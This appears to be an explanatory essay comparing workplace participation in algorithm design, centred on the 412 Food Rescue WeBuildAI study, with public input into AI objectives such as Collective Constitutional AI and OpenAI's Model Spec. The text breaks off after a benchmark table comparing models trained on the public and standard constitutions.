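# Worker participation in algorithm design as a precedent for democratic input into AI objectives

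## What an algorithm's objective is and who usually sets it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a human manager's work, such as assigning jobs, drawing up shifts, monitoring and evaluating staff, and setting pay. The software may use artificial intelligence (AI) or only a few lines of arithmetic. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) draws on a survey of over 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, and finds that such tools are common in most of these countries. Managers often said the tools improved decisions, but they also had concerns: accountability was unclear, the tools' logic was hard to follow, and workers' health had too little protection.

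Efforts to involve workers in designing the technology they use are older than this software. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a study in which people connected with a food charity helped to write its matching algorithm, traces participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1960s, where it began as a way of involving workers in planning their jobs and work environments. AI developers have recently started something that looks similar. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have all experimented with democratic processes for decisions about AI. Whether the workplace record can guide these newer experiments depends on what people are getting a say in.

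### The objective of a dispatch program

An objective is what a system's makers build or train it to bring about. In the simplest case it is a formula. Suppose a courier company uses a dispatch program to decide which driver gets which job. For every possible pairing of a driver and a job, the program computes a score, and it picks the pairing that scores highest:

score = (a × pay in dollars) − (b × distance in miles) + (c × minutes the driver has waited)

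The weights a, b and c set how much each quantity counts. Suppose a is 1, b is 3 and c is 0.1, and a $20 job comes in. Ana is one mile away and has waited 5 minutes. Ben is four miles away and has waited 30. Ana scores 20 − 3 + 0.5 = 17.5 and Ben scores 20 − 12 + 3 = 11, so Ana gets the job. If c is raised to 0.5, Ana scores 19.5 and Ben scores 23, so Ben gets the job even though neither driver has done anything differently.

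Pay added the same 20 to both scores, so it made no difference. Pay matters when one driver is free and two jobs are waiting. If Ana can take a $20 job six miles away or a $10 job one mile away, a distance weight of 3 sends her to the nearer job and a distance weight of 1 sends her to the better-paid one. Over a year, choices like these determine how much each driver earns, as do the factors the formula leaves out. For example, the formula has no term for when a driver has to be home, so needing to be back by three o'clock has no effect on the score.

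The courier company is the operator, the organisation that runs the system and can change its objective. The drivers and customers are affected people, a term that covers everyone whose work or life changes because of the system's decisions, whether or not they use the system.

A computer can find the best pairing for any given a, b and c, but Lee and colleagues argue that somebody has to make a value judgement to choose a, b and c. They give three reasons. First, a program cannot use a word such as "fair" until someone defines it. A rule that similar people should get similar treatment, for example, needs a definition of "similar". Second, values conflict. No algorithm can satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness at once, and optimisation alone will not produce a correct balance between fairness and efficiency. Third, groups disagree about what is fair. In earlier research that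 Lee and colleagues cite, some groups wanted tasks handed out at random, others wanted everyone's preferences satisfied to a similar degree, and others wanted working time to count as well. In Boston, developers built scheduling software for school start times that was meant to reduce racial disparities, but it met local resistance and the city never adopted it. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the developers overlooking other things the community cared about.

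### How a general-purpose AI model gets its aims

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets its aims in stages rather than from a short formula that someone could edit. In pre-training, the developer's computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting how text continues, using an enormous body of writing. Engineers also call these numbers weights, but nobody sets them by hand. The resulting model can continue a recipe, a legal brief or a threat, but it has no settled way of responding to requests.

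In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one, which is called a pairwise comparison. The developer uses many of these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. The objective therefore depends on human decisions about who the raters are, what guidelines they follow, which requests they see, and what happens when they disagree.

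Training against a written document puts more of the objective into words. Researchers at Anthropic proposed this approach, Constitutional AI, in 2022, according to the Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI*. In its basic form, a model rather than a human rater judges which of two answers better fits a written principle, and the developer trains on those judgements. Anthropic has since widened the document's role. Its *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude itself uses the constitution to produce training material for later versions: conversations to which the constitution is relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a target that the company trains toward and evaluates against.

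A written principle controls behaviour less directly and less reliably than a weight in a dispatch formula. If the courier company changes the weight c, the next job may go to a different driver. OpenAI can change a sentence in the Model Spec, but it still has to train a model to match, and it concedes that its models do not yet fully do so. Training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts it, and never covers every situation that users bring.

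### Who decides by default

In a workplace, the employer or platform normally chooses the algorithm's objective, or buys a product whose supplier has already chosen much of it. Drivers, for example, see the effects of that choice in the jobs they get.

AI developers write their own principles. Amanda Askell of Anthropic wrote most of the company's *Claude's Constitution*, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. Colleagues, outside reviewers and several Claude models also contributed. If Anthropic, a business customer and a user disagree about what Claude should do on a matter of safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes. (Anthropic calls the businesses that build on its models "operators", but in the sense defined above, the operator is Anthropic.) At OpenAI, any employee may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments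 approves the final version. Public feedback is one of the inputs.

OpenAI divides its rules into hard limits, which nobody outside the company can override, and defaults, which businesses and users can change by instruction. Adjustable defaults help the person using an OpenAI model, but they do little for a job applicant whose CV an employer runs through a product built on the model, since the applicant gives no instructions.

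Written principles are only one of the ways a developer shapes a model. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists other choices made across the development process: whether to build the system for a given use, which data to collect, how to label them, which model design to use, what to measure in training, and when the result is good enough to release. According to the paper, a small number of people typically make these choices centrally.

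Even projects that set out to involve outsiders seldom give them a say in the objective. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only eight gave them input into the type of model, its features, its objective function or its decision thresholds, and none let them conclude that AI was the wrong tool. The sample covers published research projects, so the figures don't measure industry practice. But these researchers wanted participation, and 12 of them, when interviewed, blamed its limits on shortages of time and money and on priorities set by people above them.

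### A say, an explanation, an appeal, an opt-out

A say over the objective is a chance to change c. It is easy to confuse with other protections against a bad decision. Under the original weights, if Ben has a right to an explanation, the company must tell him that he lost the job because he was four miles away and distance counts heavily. If he has a right of appeal, a person reviews the decision and may give him the job after all. If he can opt out, a human dispatcher handles his work, or he leaves the platform. In all of these cases, c stays at 0.1, and the next driver in Ben's position loses the job in the same way.

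The protections support one another, since Ben can hardly argue for a different weight if he does not know that weights exist. In AI, the published constitution or specification serves as the explanation. OpenAI presents the Model Spec partly as a way for outsiders to tell whether a surprising behaviour is intended or a mistake. People benefit from being able to read the rules and complain about them, but the company still writes them.

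### Levels of participation

Lee and colleagues distinguish three ways of governing an algorithm. In closed governance, the operator designs it without the people it affects. This takes few resources, and they consider it appropriate when everyone accepts the measure of success, as when the only aim is to shorten volunteers' drives. It works best where people already trust the operator. In mediated governance, people give their views through interviews, surveys or models of their preferences, and designers decide how to use them. This suits an operator that wants advice but intends to keep full control. In direct governance, the participants' input goes into the finished algorithm. Lee and colleagues recommend this where the service depends on people's trust and motivation, where procedural fairness matters a great deal, or where a community already governs itself.

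Labour relations has its own terms for how workers take part in decisions. Under consultation, the operator must inform people and hear their views, but decides alone. In bargaining, a union and an employer negotiate terms, and each can refuse to sign. Codetermination gives workers' representatives a legal right to share in a decision, so the employer cannot make it alone. Often the representatives are a works council, a body that the firm's employees elect.

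In the best-documented recent exercise in public input on AI models, OpenAI consulted the public voluntarily and decided how to use the responses. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, found broad agreement, and adopted some changes where the two differed.

| Arrangement | Workplace example | AI example |
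|---|---|---|
| Closed | The courier company sets a, b and c itself | Anthropic writes Claude's constitution, with comments from reviewers |
| Mediated | The company interviews drivers, and its engineers then choose the weights | OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec |
| Consultation | The EU's 2024 platform-work directive: platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives about substantial changes to automated systems | No such duty appears in OpenAI's or Anthropic's account of how it writes its principles |
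| Bargaining | The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract: studios may not require writers to use AI software | None in either account |
| Codetermination | Germany's Works Constitution Act: a firm needs its works council's agreement, or a conciliation committee's ruling, to introduce devices that monitor staff | None in either account |
| Direct | Participants' models vote on where a food charity sends donations | Closest case: Collective Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic trained a research model on principles from members of the American public |

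Lee and colleagues' levels describe how a person's opinion reaches the algorithm. The labour terms describe whether the operator can go ahead when people object. An arrangement can score high on one and low on the other. For example, volunteers might set every weight in a program that the operator is free to switch off, while a works council might block a program without having seen its weights.

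Ovadya and colleagues try to measure power over the decision with a single scale for AI, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. At level 0 the developer decides alone, and at level 1 a democratic process informs the decision. At level 2 the process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the developer amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand. At level 3 the rules are binding. At level 4 the process starts automatically after a predefined event, such as the release of a new model, and at level 5 the participants' institutions also control when and how such processes run. On this view, higher levels are not always better, because a binding process commits the developer to a poor decision if the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative.

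### When one case is a precedent for another

A workplace case is a usable precedent for AI if the same mechanism operates in both and the conditions it needs hold in both. The fact that two projects both involve "participation" and "algorithms" is weak evidence that what happened in one will happen in the other.

At the food charity, people compared pairs of concrete cases and said which they preferred, and a program inferred from their answers how much each factor mattered to them. Human raters of chatbot answers do much the same, so the mechanism carries over, but it is less certain that the conditions do. The charity's participants knew the service at first hand and dealt with some eight to ten factors that they could understand. Lee and colleagues say that an algorithm with hundreds of factors would need further research, and two answers from a language model can differ in more ways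 than anyone could list.

A works council gets its influence differently, because the employer cannot lawfully proceed without it. That requires a statute, a defined workforce and an elected body, and a survey of a thousand volunteers has none of these. The record of works councils therefore cannot show that such surveys will change anything, though it may show what a stronger arrangement would need. Failures, too, carry over only when the conditions that produced them are present in the new case. If employers who are free to ignore workers' priorities drop them once they cost money, there is reason to expect a developer with the same freedom and similar costs to do the same. The difference between a system that distributes food and one that produces text matters only if it changes one of those conditions.

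People who have thought about these cases hold three broad positions. Some think affected people can write an objective themselves, given suitable tools. Others think having a say matters only as far as people have the power to back it up. A third group thinks operators, experts and legislatures should keep setting objectives. Choosing between these positions means answering four questions: whether anyone can capture people's priorities reliably, how to combine priorities that conflict, what happens when those priorities cost the operator money or reduce its control, and what changes when the system is a general-purpose AI model.

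## The case that affected people can write an objective: a food charity's matching algorithm

The best evidence that affected people can write an objective comes from 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that moves surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations that can use it. Over a year, Lee and colleagues worked with the charity's staff, volunteer drivers, donors and recipient organisations. Each participant built a small computer model of their priorities, and a program combined the models to recommend where each donation should go.

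Lee and colleagues had reason to expect this to work, since people often know more about their own needs than a designer does and tend to trust a service more if they helped to make it. Earlier studies had collected the public's opinions about algorithms, but a designer then had to interpret them and turn them into code. Lee and colleagues wanted to remove that step because it can introduce the designer's errors and biases.

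### The charity's problem

When a grocery store has food that is about to expire, it calls 412 Food Rescue. At the time of the study, a dispatcher at the charity picked a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and posted the trip on an app, where a volunteer could sign up to drive it. On a busy day each dispatcher had over 100 donations to place. Dispatchers often chose an organisation that was convenient or that they remembered from a recent delivery, and 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations, though nobody had planned it that way. The charity wanted software that would lighten the dispatchers' load and spread the food more evenly.

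The charity still had to decide how much extra driving to accept for a fairer distribution. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so a program that always picked the nearest recipient would keep drives short but send a lot of food to places that need it less. One that favoured the neediest recipients could mean longer drives and make volunteers harder to find. The staff did not know how to balance distance against need, and Lee and colleagues say this is why the staff were open to outside participation. An operator that already knew what it wanted, or that stood to lose money, would have had less reason to agree.

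### Who took part

The charity emailed its contact list, and the researchers accepted people roughly in the order they replied while checking for variety. The 23 participants were the three employees who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. The researchers paid $10 an hour. Fifteen participants finished all the individual sessions, including all three employees but only two of the six donors. The rest dropped out when their schedules or jobs changed.

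All but one of the participants were white, and of the 16 who answered a demographic survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. Nobody who relies on the donated food took part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally did not know how the food reached them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the pantries and shelters represented their interests. *Computational Perspectives on Democracy* (Kahng, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's co-authors, recommends including clients in future work.

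The volunteers also only partly resemble a firm's workforce. The program would affect how far they drive, but it would not set their pay or hours, and they can ignore any trip on the app. The three employees were paid workers, and the software would take over part of their job. But they also represented the operator, so their answers cannot show how workers' priorities differ from management's.

### Turning one person's answers into a formula

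The researchers first needed a list of factors for the program to weigh. In an earlier study they had asked people connected with the charity what a fair allocation would look like, and they kept the factors that came up most often and had reliable data behind them. There were eight:

- travel time from the donor
- the number of clients the organisation serves
- median income in the clients' neighbourhood
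- the neighbourhood's poverty rate
- its access to fresh and healthy food
- weeks since the organisation last received a donation
- donations received in the past three months
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat

The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have hinted at clients' race, gender or age and drawn prejudiced answers. The factors came from the community, but the researchers chose among them, and a concern that nobody had measured could not become a factor.

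In the first session, each participant saw pairs of imaginary recipient organisations on a screen, with randomly generated values for these factors, and said which of each pair should get the donation. Participants answered 40 to 50 of these questions in an hour while thinking aloud. A computer then looked for a set of weights that would reproduce the answers. It assumed a linear utility, meaning that a person's score for an organisation is a weighted sum of its features. The courier company's dispatch score is also a weighted sum, but here the weights come from the answers of someone the program affects.

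Lee and colleagues write the score as μᵢ(x) = βᵢᵀx, where x lists an organisation's features and βᵢ lists person i's weights.

Suppose one volunteer's weights are −0.5 for travel time, 0.8 for poverty rate and 0.4 for weeks since the last donation, with every feature rescaled from 0 to 1. A nearby pantry in a better-off area that recently received food has values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so it scores −0.10 + 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.18. A pantry that is farther away, in a poor neighbourhood, and has waited longer for a donation has values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, so it scores −0.30 + 0.64 + 0.20 = 0.54. The model sends the food to the second pantry because its score is higher.

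People don't answer with perfect consistency, so the method allows for error. In the version that Lee and colleagues chose, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a person's impression of an organisation on any given question is its score plus a random amount from a bell curve, and the person picks whichever organisation comes out higher at that moment. If the errors are independent and all have the same spread σ, the probability of choosing x over y is

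Φ((μᵢ(x) − μᵢ(y)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With a σ of 0.25, the volunteer above would choose the farther pantry about 85% of the time. If the two scores were equal, the choice would be a coin toss. To find someone's weights, the computer starts with a guess, works out how well the guess accounts for the person's actual answers, and adjusts the weights step by step to improve the fit.

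The researchers assumed that each answer reflected the participant's opinion about which donation would do more good for society, rather than what the participant stood to gain. That assumption is reasonable in a charity, but it would be harder to defend if a platform asked drivers how to share out paid jobs, because each driver's income would depend on the result.

The linear formula was also a compromise. The researchers tried neural networks, decision trees and models with curved relationships, but the linear version predicted people's answers best, probably because there were so few answers to learn from. According to Kahng, several participants preferred medium-sized organisations, since each delivery is only a carload of food. A linear score cannot represent that preference because it can only rise or fall steadily with size.

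In the second session, participants wrote an alternative model by hand. They gave points to the levels of each factor, tried their rules on three to five new pairs, and adjusted the points if they disliked the results. Afterwards, 13 participants answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

The third session compared the two models. Each participant had answered 50 new comparisons beforehand, and the researchers checked how often each model gave the same answer as the person. They drew both models as graphs without saying which was which, and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 people who reached this session chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. The accuracy figures that Lee and colleagues give for 14 of them average about 83% for the learned models and 78% for the written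 rules, against 50% for guessing. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% for a volunteer to 94% for a pantry worker.

This comparison somewhat favors the learned models, because many people had trained theirs last and so those models reflected their latest thinking. One shelter director chose his written rules even though they matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles rather than a series of individual cases. Some people also expressed different priorities under the two methods.

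Even so, the sessions support the central claim of the first position. None of the participants had a background in programming, and those who finished produced a working formula that they recognised as expressing their own view. Each of them needed several sessions of an hour or more with a researcher to do this.

### Models that vote

The participants could not meet every time a grocery store called, so the algorithm used predictions of their votes instead. Kahng calls this virtual democracy and traces it to work by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues on the ethical choices of self-driving cars. It has three steps: collect people's preferences on example cases, train a model of each person's preferences, and use the models to predict how those people would vote on each new case. Noothigattu and colleagues had 1.3 million voters and needed decisions in a split second, so they merged all the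 models into one summary in advance. The charity had only 23 models and could wait about five seconds, which was enough time to compute every model's ranking of the organisations for each new donation.

The program treats each model's ranking as a ballot and combines the ballots with the Borda rule. With m options, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. The option with the most points wins. Lee and colleagues illustrate the rule with two voters, one who ranks three options a, b, c and another who ranks them b, c, a.

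| Option | Points from voter 1 | Points from voter 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final order is b, a, c. Option a is one voter's favourite, but the other voter puts it last, so it loses to b, which does well with both.

Kahng and colleagues chose this rule because the ballots are predictions, some of which will be wrong, and they wanted the result to usually match the one produced by the rankings people would have given themselves. They proved that if one option beats another by a wide enough margin in true Borda points, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that this guarantee fails for a large family of other rules, which rank every pair of options by majority preference whenever those preferences form a consistent order. These rules can reverse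 a pair even when the true margins are large.

The proof assumes that each model's errors are random and independent of the other models' errors, which may not hold here. If several participants prefer medium-sized organisations and the linear formula misrepresents all of them in the same way, adding more voters will not cancel the mistake. Kahng also puts the models' accuracy on pairs of options at roughly 90%, higher than the 83% average in the third session.

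The researchers let participants say how much each group's votes should count. All but one thought the groups should have different shares, and their proposals averaged as follows.

| Group | Share of the vote | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

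Thirteen of the 15 people who answered gave the staff the largest share, reasoning that staff ran the service and knew most about it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or joint last, because a donor's involvement ends when the food leaves the building. A staff member's model therefore counts for about five times as much as a volunteer's, and most of the people who wanted this were not on the staff.

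The final algorithm combined votes from all 23 models, including those of the eight people who had left early. Their learned models predicted about 82% of the answers that the researchers had held back for testing, but these eight never attended the session in which the others inspected their own models and could reject them. The researchers alone judged that these eight models were good enough to include.

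Lee and colleagues doubt that anyone could gain by giving false answers, because the same model will vote on many future donations that nobody can foresee. This argument is convincing for any single donation, but the director of a large pantry would benefit from extra weight on size in almost every decision, and could overstate its importance without predicting any of the donations. With about 3 votes in 100, one director would gain very little, though a group acting together might gain more.

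The participants' formula ranked the organisations, but the charity's dispatcher still made the final decision. The program showed the dispatcher its top twelve organisations, along with their Borda scores, how each group had ranked them, and the features that made them stand out. Almost all the participants approved of this arrangement. One employee pointed out that the computer would never know that a particular organisation loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

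### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on the charity's records for March to August 2018, which covered 1,760 donations from 169 donors and 380 eligible recipient organisations. They compared its choices of recipient with the dispatchers' and with those of a program that picked at random. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

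| Measure | Human dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to a single organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate where donations went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income where donations went | $42,255 | $40,275 |

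Random allocation had a Gini index of 32, which is probably close to the lowest possible given opening hours and the types of food organisations accept. The algorithm brought the index most of the way down to that level while also favouring poorer areas and shortening the drives.

Everyone had expected a fairer algorithm to require more driving, but in this test it did not. This is probably because the dispatchers' choices had been neither especially fair nor especially efficient. They worked from memory under time pressure, and a program that checks every eligible organisation can improve on both fairness and efficiency. It is therefore hard to say how much of the gain came from participation. Lee and colleagues compared their algorithm with the dispatchers and with random choice, but not with a sensible formula written by an engineer or a manager alone, which might have done as well.

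*Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes another food charity, an Indiana programme that sends rejected truckloads of food to food banks. There, too, a small share of the possible recipients was getting most of the donations. Researchers looked for a matching rule that would be fair to food banks and efficient for truck drivers, and they chose one using mathematical guarantees and experiments. The Pittsburgh test shows that a formula written by affected people can perform well, but experts can also work on uneven distribution without them.

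The simulation was also easier than real life. It accounted for opening hours and food types, but it assumed that pantries accepted every delivery and volunteers claimed every trip. In practice, a dispatcher would also choose from the list of twelve, and might keep choosing the same familiar names when in a hurry.

### Trust in the algorithm and in the charity

In interviews, all the participants said that the charity's concern for fairness and its openness to several groups had increased their trust in both the algorithm and the charity. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had discovered how hard the decisions were. Four felt more motivated to be involved. One volunteer had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complicated choices, but after the third session he said he trusted it wholeheartedly.

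The staff also learned that volunteers' priorities varied. They had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave as much weight to recipients' needs. One employee began to wonder whether she had been hearing only from the people who complained. Each employee had been applying their own interpretation of the charity's mission, and they now found that they disagreed, for example about whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations.

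One volunteer, a woman in her twenties, trusted the charity less after taking part. The researchers had shown participants the average model for each group, and she saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. She concluded that the staff held different principles. She still thought the algorithm was fair, because everyone had helped to make it, but she could not tell whether others had put as much effort into their models as she had.

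Her reaction is only one of 15, but it shows a risk for operators. If the charity had designed the algorithm privately, she would never have seen the gap between her priorities and the staff's. That gap was fairly small, since every group ranked distance among its top three factors and everyone favoured needier recipients. The gap between a company and its drivers could be much larger, and seeing it might damage trust more often.

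The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence that people can build models. The participants had volunteered, were already involved with the charity, and were talking to the researchers who had built the system. The study had no comparison group of people who had only been told about the algorithm. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, and that kind of trust would be hard to build with thousands of people. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they measured attitudes, and that only real use would show how people behave over time.

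### What the charity uses now

In 2019 Lee and colleagues said their next step was to put the algorithm into use. They had already connected its interface to the charity's customer database, but participants tried it only on a researcher's laptop. Two years later, Kahng still described deployment as something yet to happen. *Current Projects*, a list of work in progress at UT Austin, where Lee now does research, includes the food rescue project and mentions efforts to extend the method to more organisations, but it does not mention a working installation. There appears to be no published report that the voting models have ever allocated a real donation.

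The charity's dispatchers now use Suggested Nonprofits, a feature introduced in 2024 by Food Rescue Hero, a software platform for food charities. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, the work began as a partnership with Lee and a colleague, who helped to identify the factors that matter in choosing a recipient. When a dispatcher enters a donation, the software removes organisations that are closed or cannot take that kind of food. It then ranks the rest, favouring those that are close to the donor or have not received anything for a while. The account does not mention individual models, votes or shares for different groups.

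In the 2019 study, the charity's staff weighted travel time and time since the last donation far above the other factors. Donors, recipients and volunteers spread their weight more evenly, and the new ranking omits the measures of neighbourhood need that some of them cared about. Food Rescue Hero says it wanted to include data on food insecurity, but this is not measured consistently across the areas where its partners work, so using the data would have helped some charities and not others. It hopes to add the data if national standards appear. Nothing suggests that anyone set out to drop the participants' priorities, but the current tool ranks recipients much as the staff alone would have.

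The new tool may well have made the distribution fairer. A lead dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue praises it for helping experienced staff to send food to newer and underserved organisations. Hannah Ridge, the platform's director of partner success, reports that organisations in the lowest quarter for deliveries have since doubled the number they receive. This figure comes from the operator and has no comparison group. Organisations that receive unusually few deliveries in one period will often receive more in the next, so some of the increase might have happened without the software.

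Ridge also argues that only a human can balance efficiency against equity, and that software should just support that person's judgement. The 2019 participants also liked having a dispatcher make the final choice, but they had set the balance themselves before the dispatcher saw the list. Now the platform's designers decide what moves an organisation up the ranking, and the charity's employees decide the rest.

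412 Food Rescue has also tried researchers' software in other parts of its work. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes an algorithm that helps the charity cope with uncertainty about whether volunteers will turn up. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to sort volunteers' written feedback, which helps organisers see which problems are most pressing and where to spend their time. The charity has used the tool since May 2025, and it had processed more than 1,200 comments when its developers described it. Volunteers can influence the service this way, but in Lee and colleagues' terms this is mediated governance, because staff read the results and decide what to change.

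## The case that the public can do the same for AI models

The food charity's participants knew the service and only had to weigh eight factors. A general-purpose AI model answers requests on almost any subject, so nobody can give the public a similar list. Researchers who want ordinary people to shape these models have mostly asked them to vote on written principles or rank sample answers, then turned the results into a form developers can use.

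*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should not be the only people to decide how a language model behaves. It cites evidence that current models express the values of a limited part of society. It adds that people disagree about what counts as harm, and that those who suffer most from it are well placed to recognise it. The paper adopts the philosopher Iason Gabriel's idea that it is enough to find principles that people widely regard as fair, through a procedure that gives no one an arbitrary advantage, without having to find the true moral theory and program it into a machine. Someone who dislikes a few of the principles may still accept the result if the procedure was fair.

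### Collecting principles from the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, tried to train a model to reflect public opinion. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative of the population in age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools could not balance the sample by race.

They also admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In trials without this filter, the researchers received more junk submissions. The filter probably left them with participants who were more interested in AI than most Americans. The researchers did not expect it to distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but it is much easier to have heard of ChatGPT than to meet both requirements.

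The participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The instructions told them that the researchers would use the rules to instruct an AI chatbot, and that they would be playing a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. For each statement they chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure", and after 30 votes they could write a statement themselves. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which is about 38 votes each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement.)

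The researchers wrote the first 21 statements because people in the trials had been confused without examples. They based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues doubt that these 21 seed statements made much difference, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. However, at least nine of the 21 survive in the final document, alone or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. The participants might well have proposed "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive" on their own, but it was already one of the seed statements.

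The researchers also moderated the submissions using criteria they had set beforehand, removing duplicates, nonsense, and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand. Where they could, they reworded a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no ability to report anything. A participant who wanted Anthropic to build that ability had no way to ask for it in this process. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

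### From votes to a constitution

To choose among the 275, the researchers first divided the participants into groups that voted alike. Polis places each person on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, and an algorithm then looks for clusters on the map. It found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, which is more than the 1,002 people in the reported sample.)

The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, or GAC. For each group, they estimated the probability that a randomly chosen member would agree with the statement, and they multiplied the results. With two groups,

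GAC = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

If 98% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 81% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.49 (0.98 × 0.50). Multiplying the two rates keeps a large group from outvoting a small one. The actual scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64 and a median of 0.70.

The cut-off came from the length of Anthropic's existing constitution. Two researchers counted 95 separate ideas in that document, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would have scored 0.72 and just missed it. Huang and colleagues chose this length because they expected their training method, which they had not modified, to work best on a document of similar size. They acknowledge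 that there was no correct cut-off, and that they could have kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight.

Three researchers then merged statements that repeated one another, reducing six about avoiding harm to three, for example. Anthropic's own constitution contains repetition, but the researchers did not want an idea to count for more just because several people had submitted it. As a result, a principle that almost everyone supported counts for no more than one that barely passed.

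Finally, the researchers reworded the statements to suit the training method, which needs an instruction for choosing between two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This can change the meaning. If "The AI should not lie" becomes an instruction to choose the more honest of two responses, it no longer forbids lying and can favour a response that is still partly dishonest. Participants voted on the original statements, and the researchers alone decided the final wording of 75 principles.

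Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how much people agreed. For the median statement, the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing was about 75 percentage points. They suggest that public participation in AI could rise above partisan divisions. But few people would oppose statements such as "The AI should be kind", and many of the statements were like this. On one harder question, the researchers had supplied two opposing statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had the support of both groups, so the constitution takes no position on the question.

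### The public's model and the company's model

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the constitution it was then using for Claude, which Huang and colleagues call the Standard constitution. Everything else was the same, including the pre-training data, the number of training steps and the random seeds, so any difference between the two models should come from the constitutions.

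Both models learned to be helpful from the same human ratings. The constitutions guided the part of the training that makes a model harmless, in which the researchers gave both models the same harmful prompts. Huang and colleagues later thought that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better. For example, one of the public's 75 principles is "Choose the response that is most creative", which probably had little effect on responses to harmful prompts.

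The two constitutions share about half their concepts by the researchers' own count, though some of that overlap comes from the seed statements. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and over half of its principles encourage good behaviour instead of discouraging bad behaviour. It leaves out several of Anthropic's concerns, such as the model sounding like a doctor or producing material unsuitable for children.

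The models scored as follows, with Claude Instant 1.2, a public product of the same size, for reference.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

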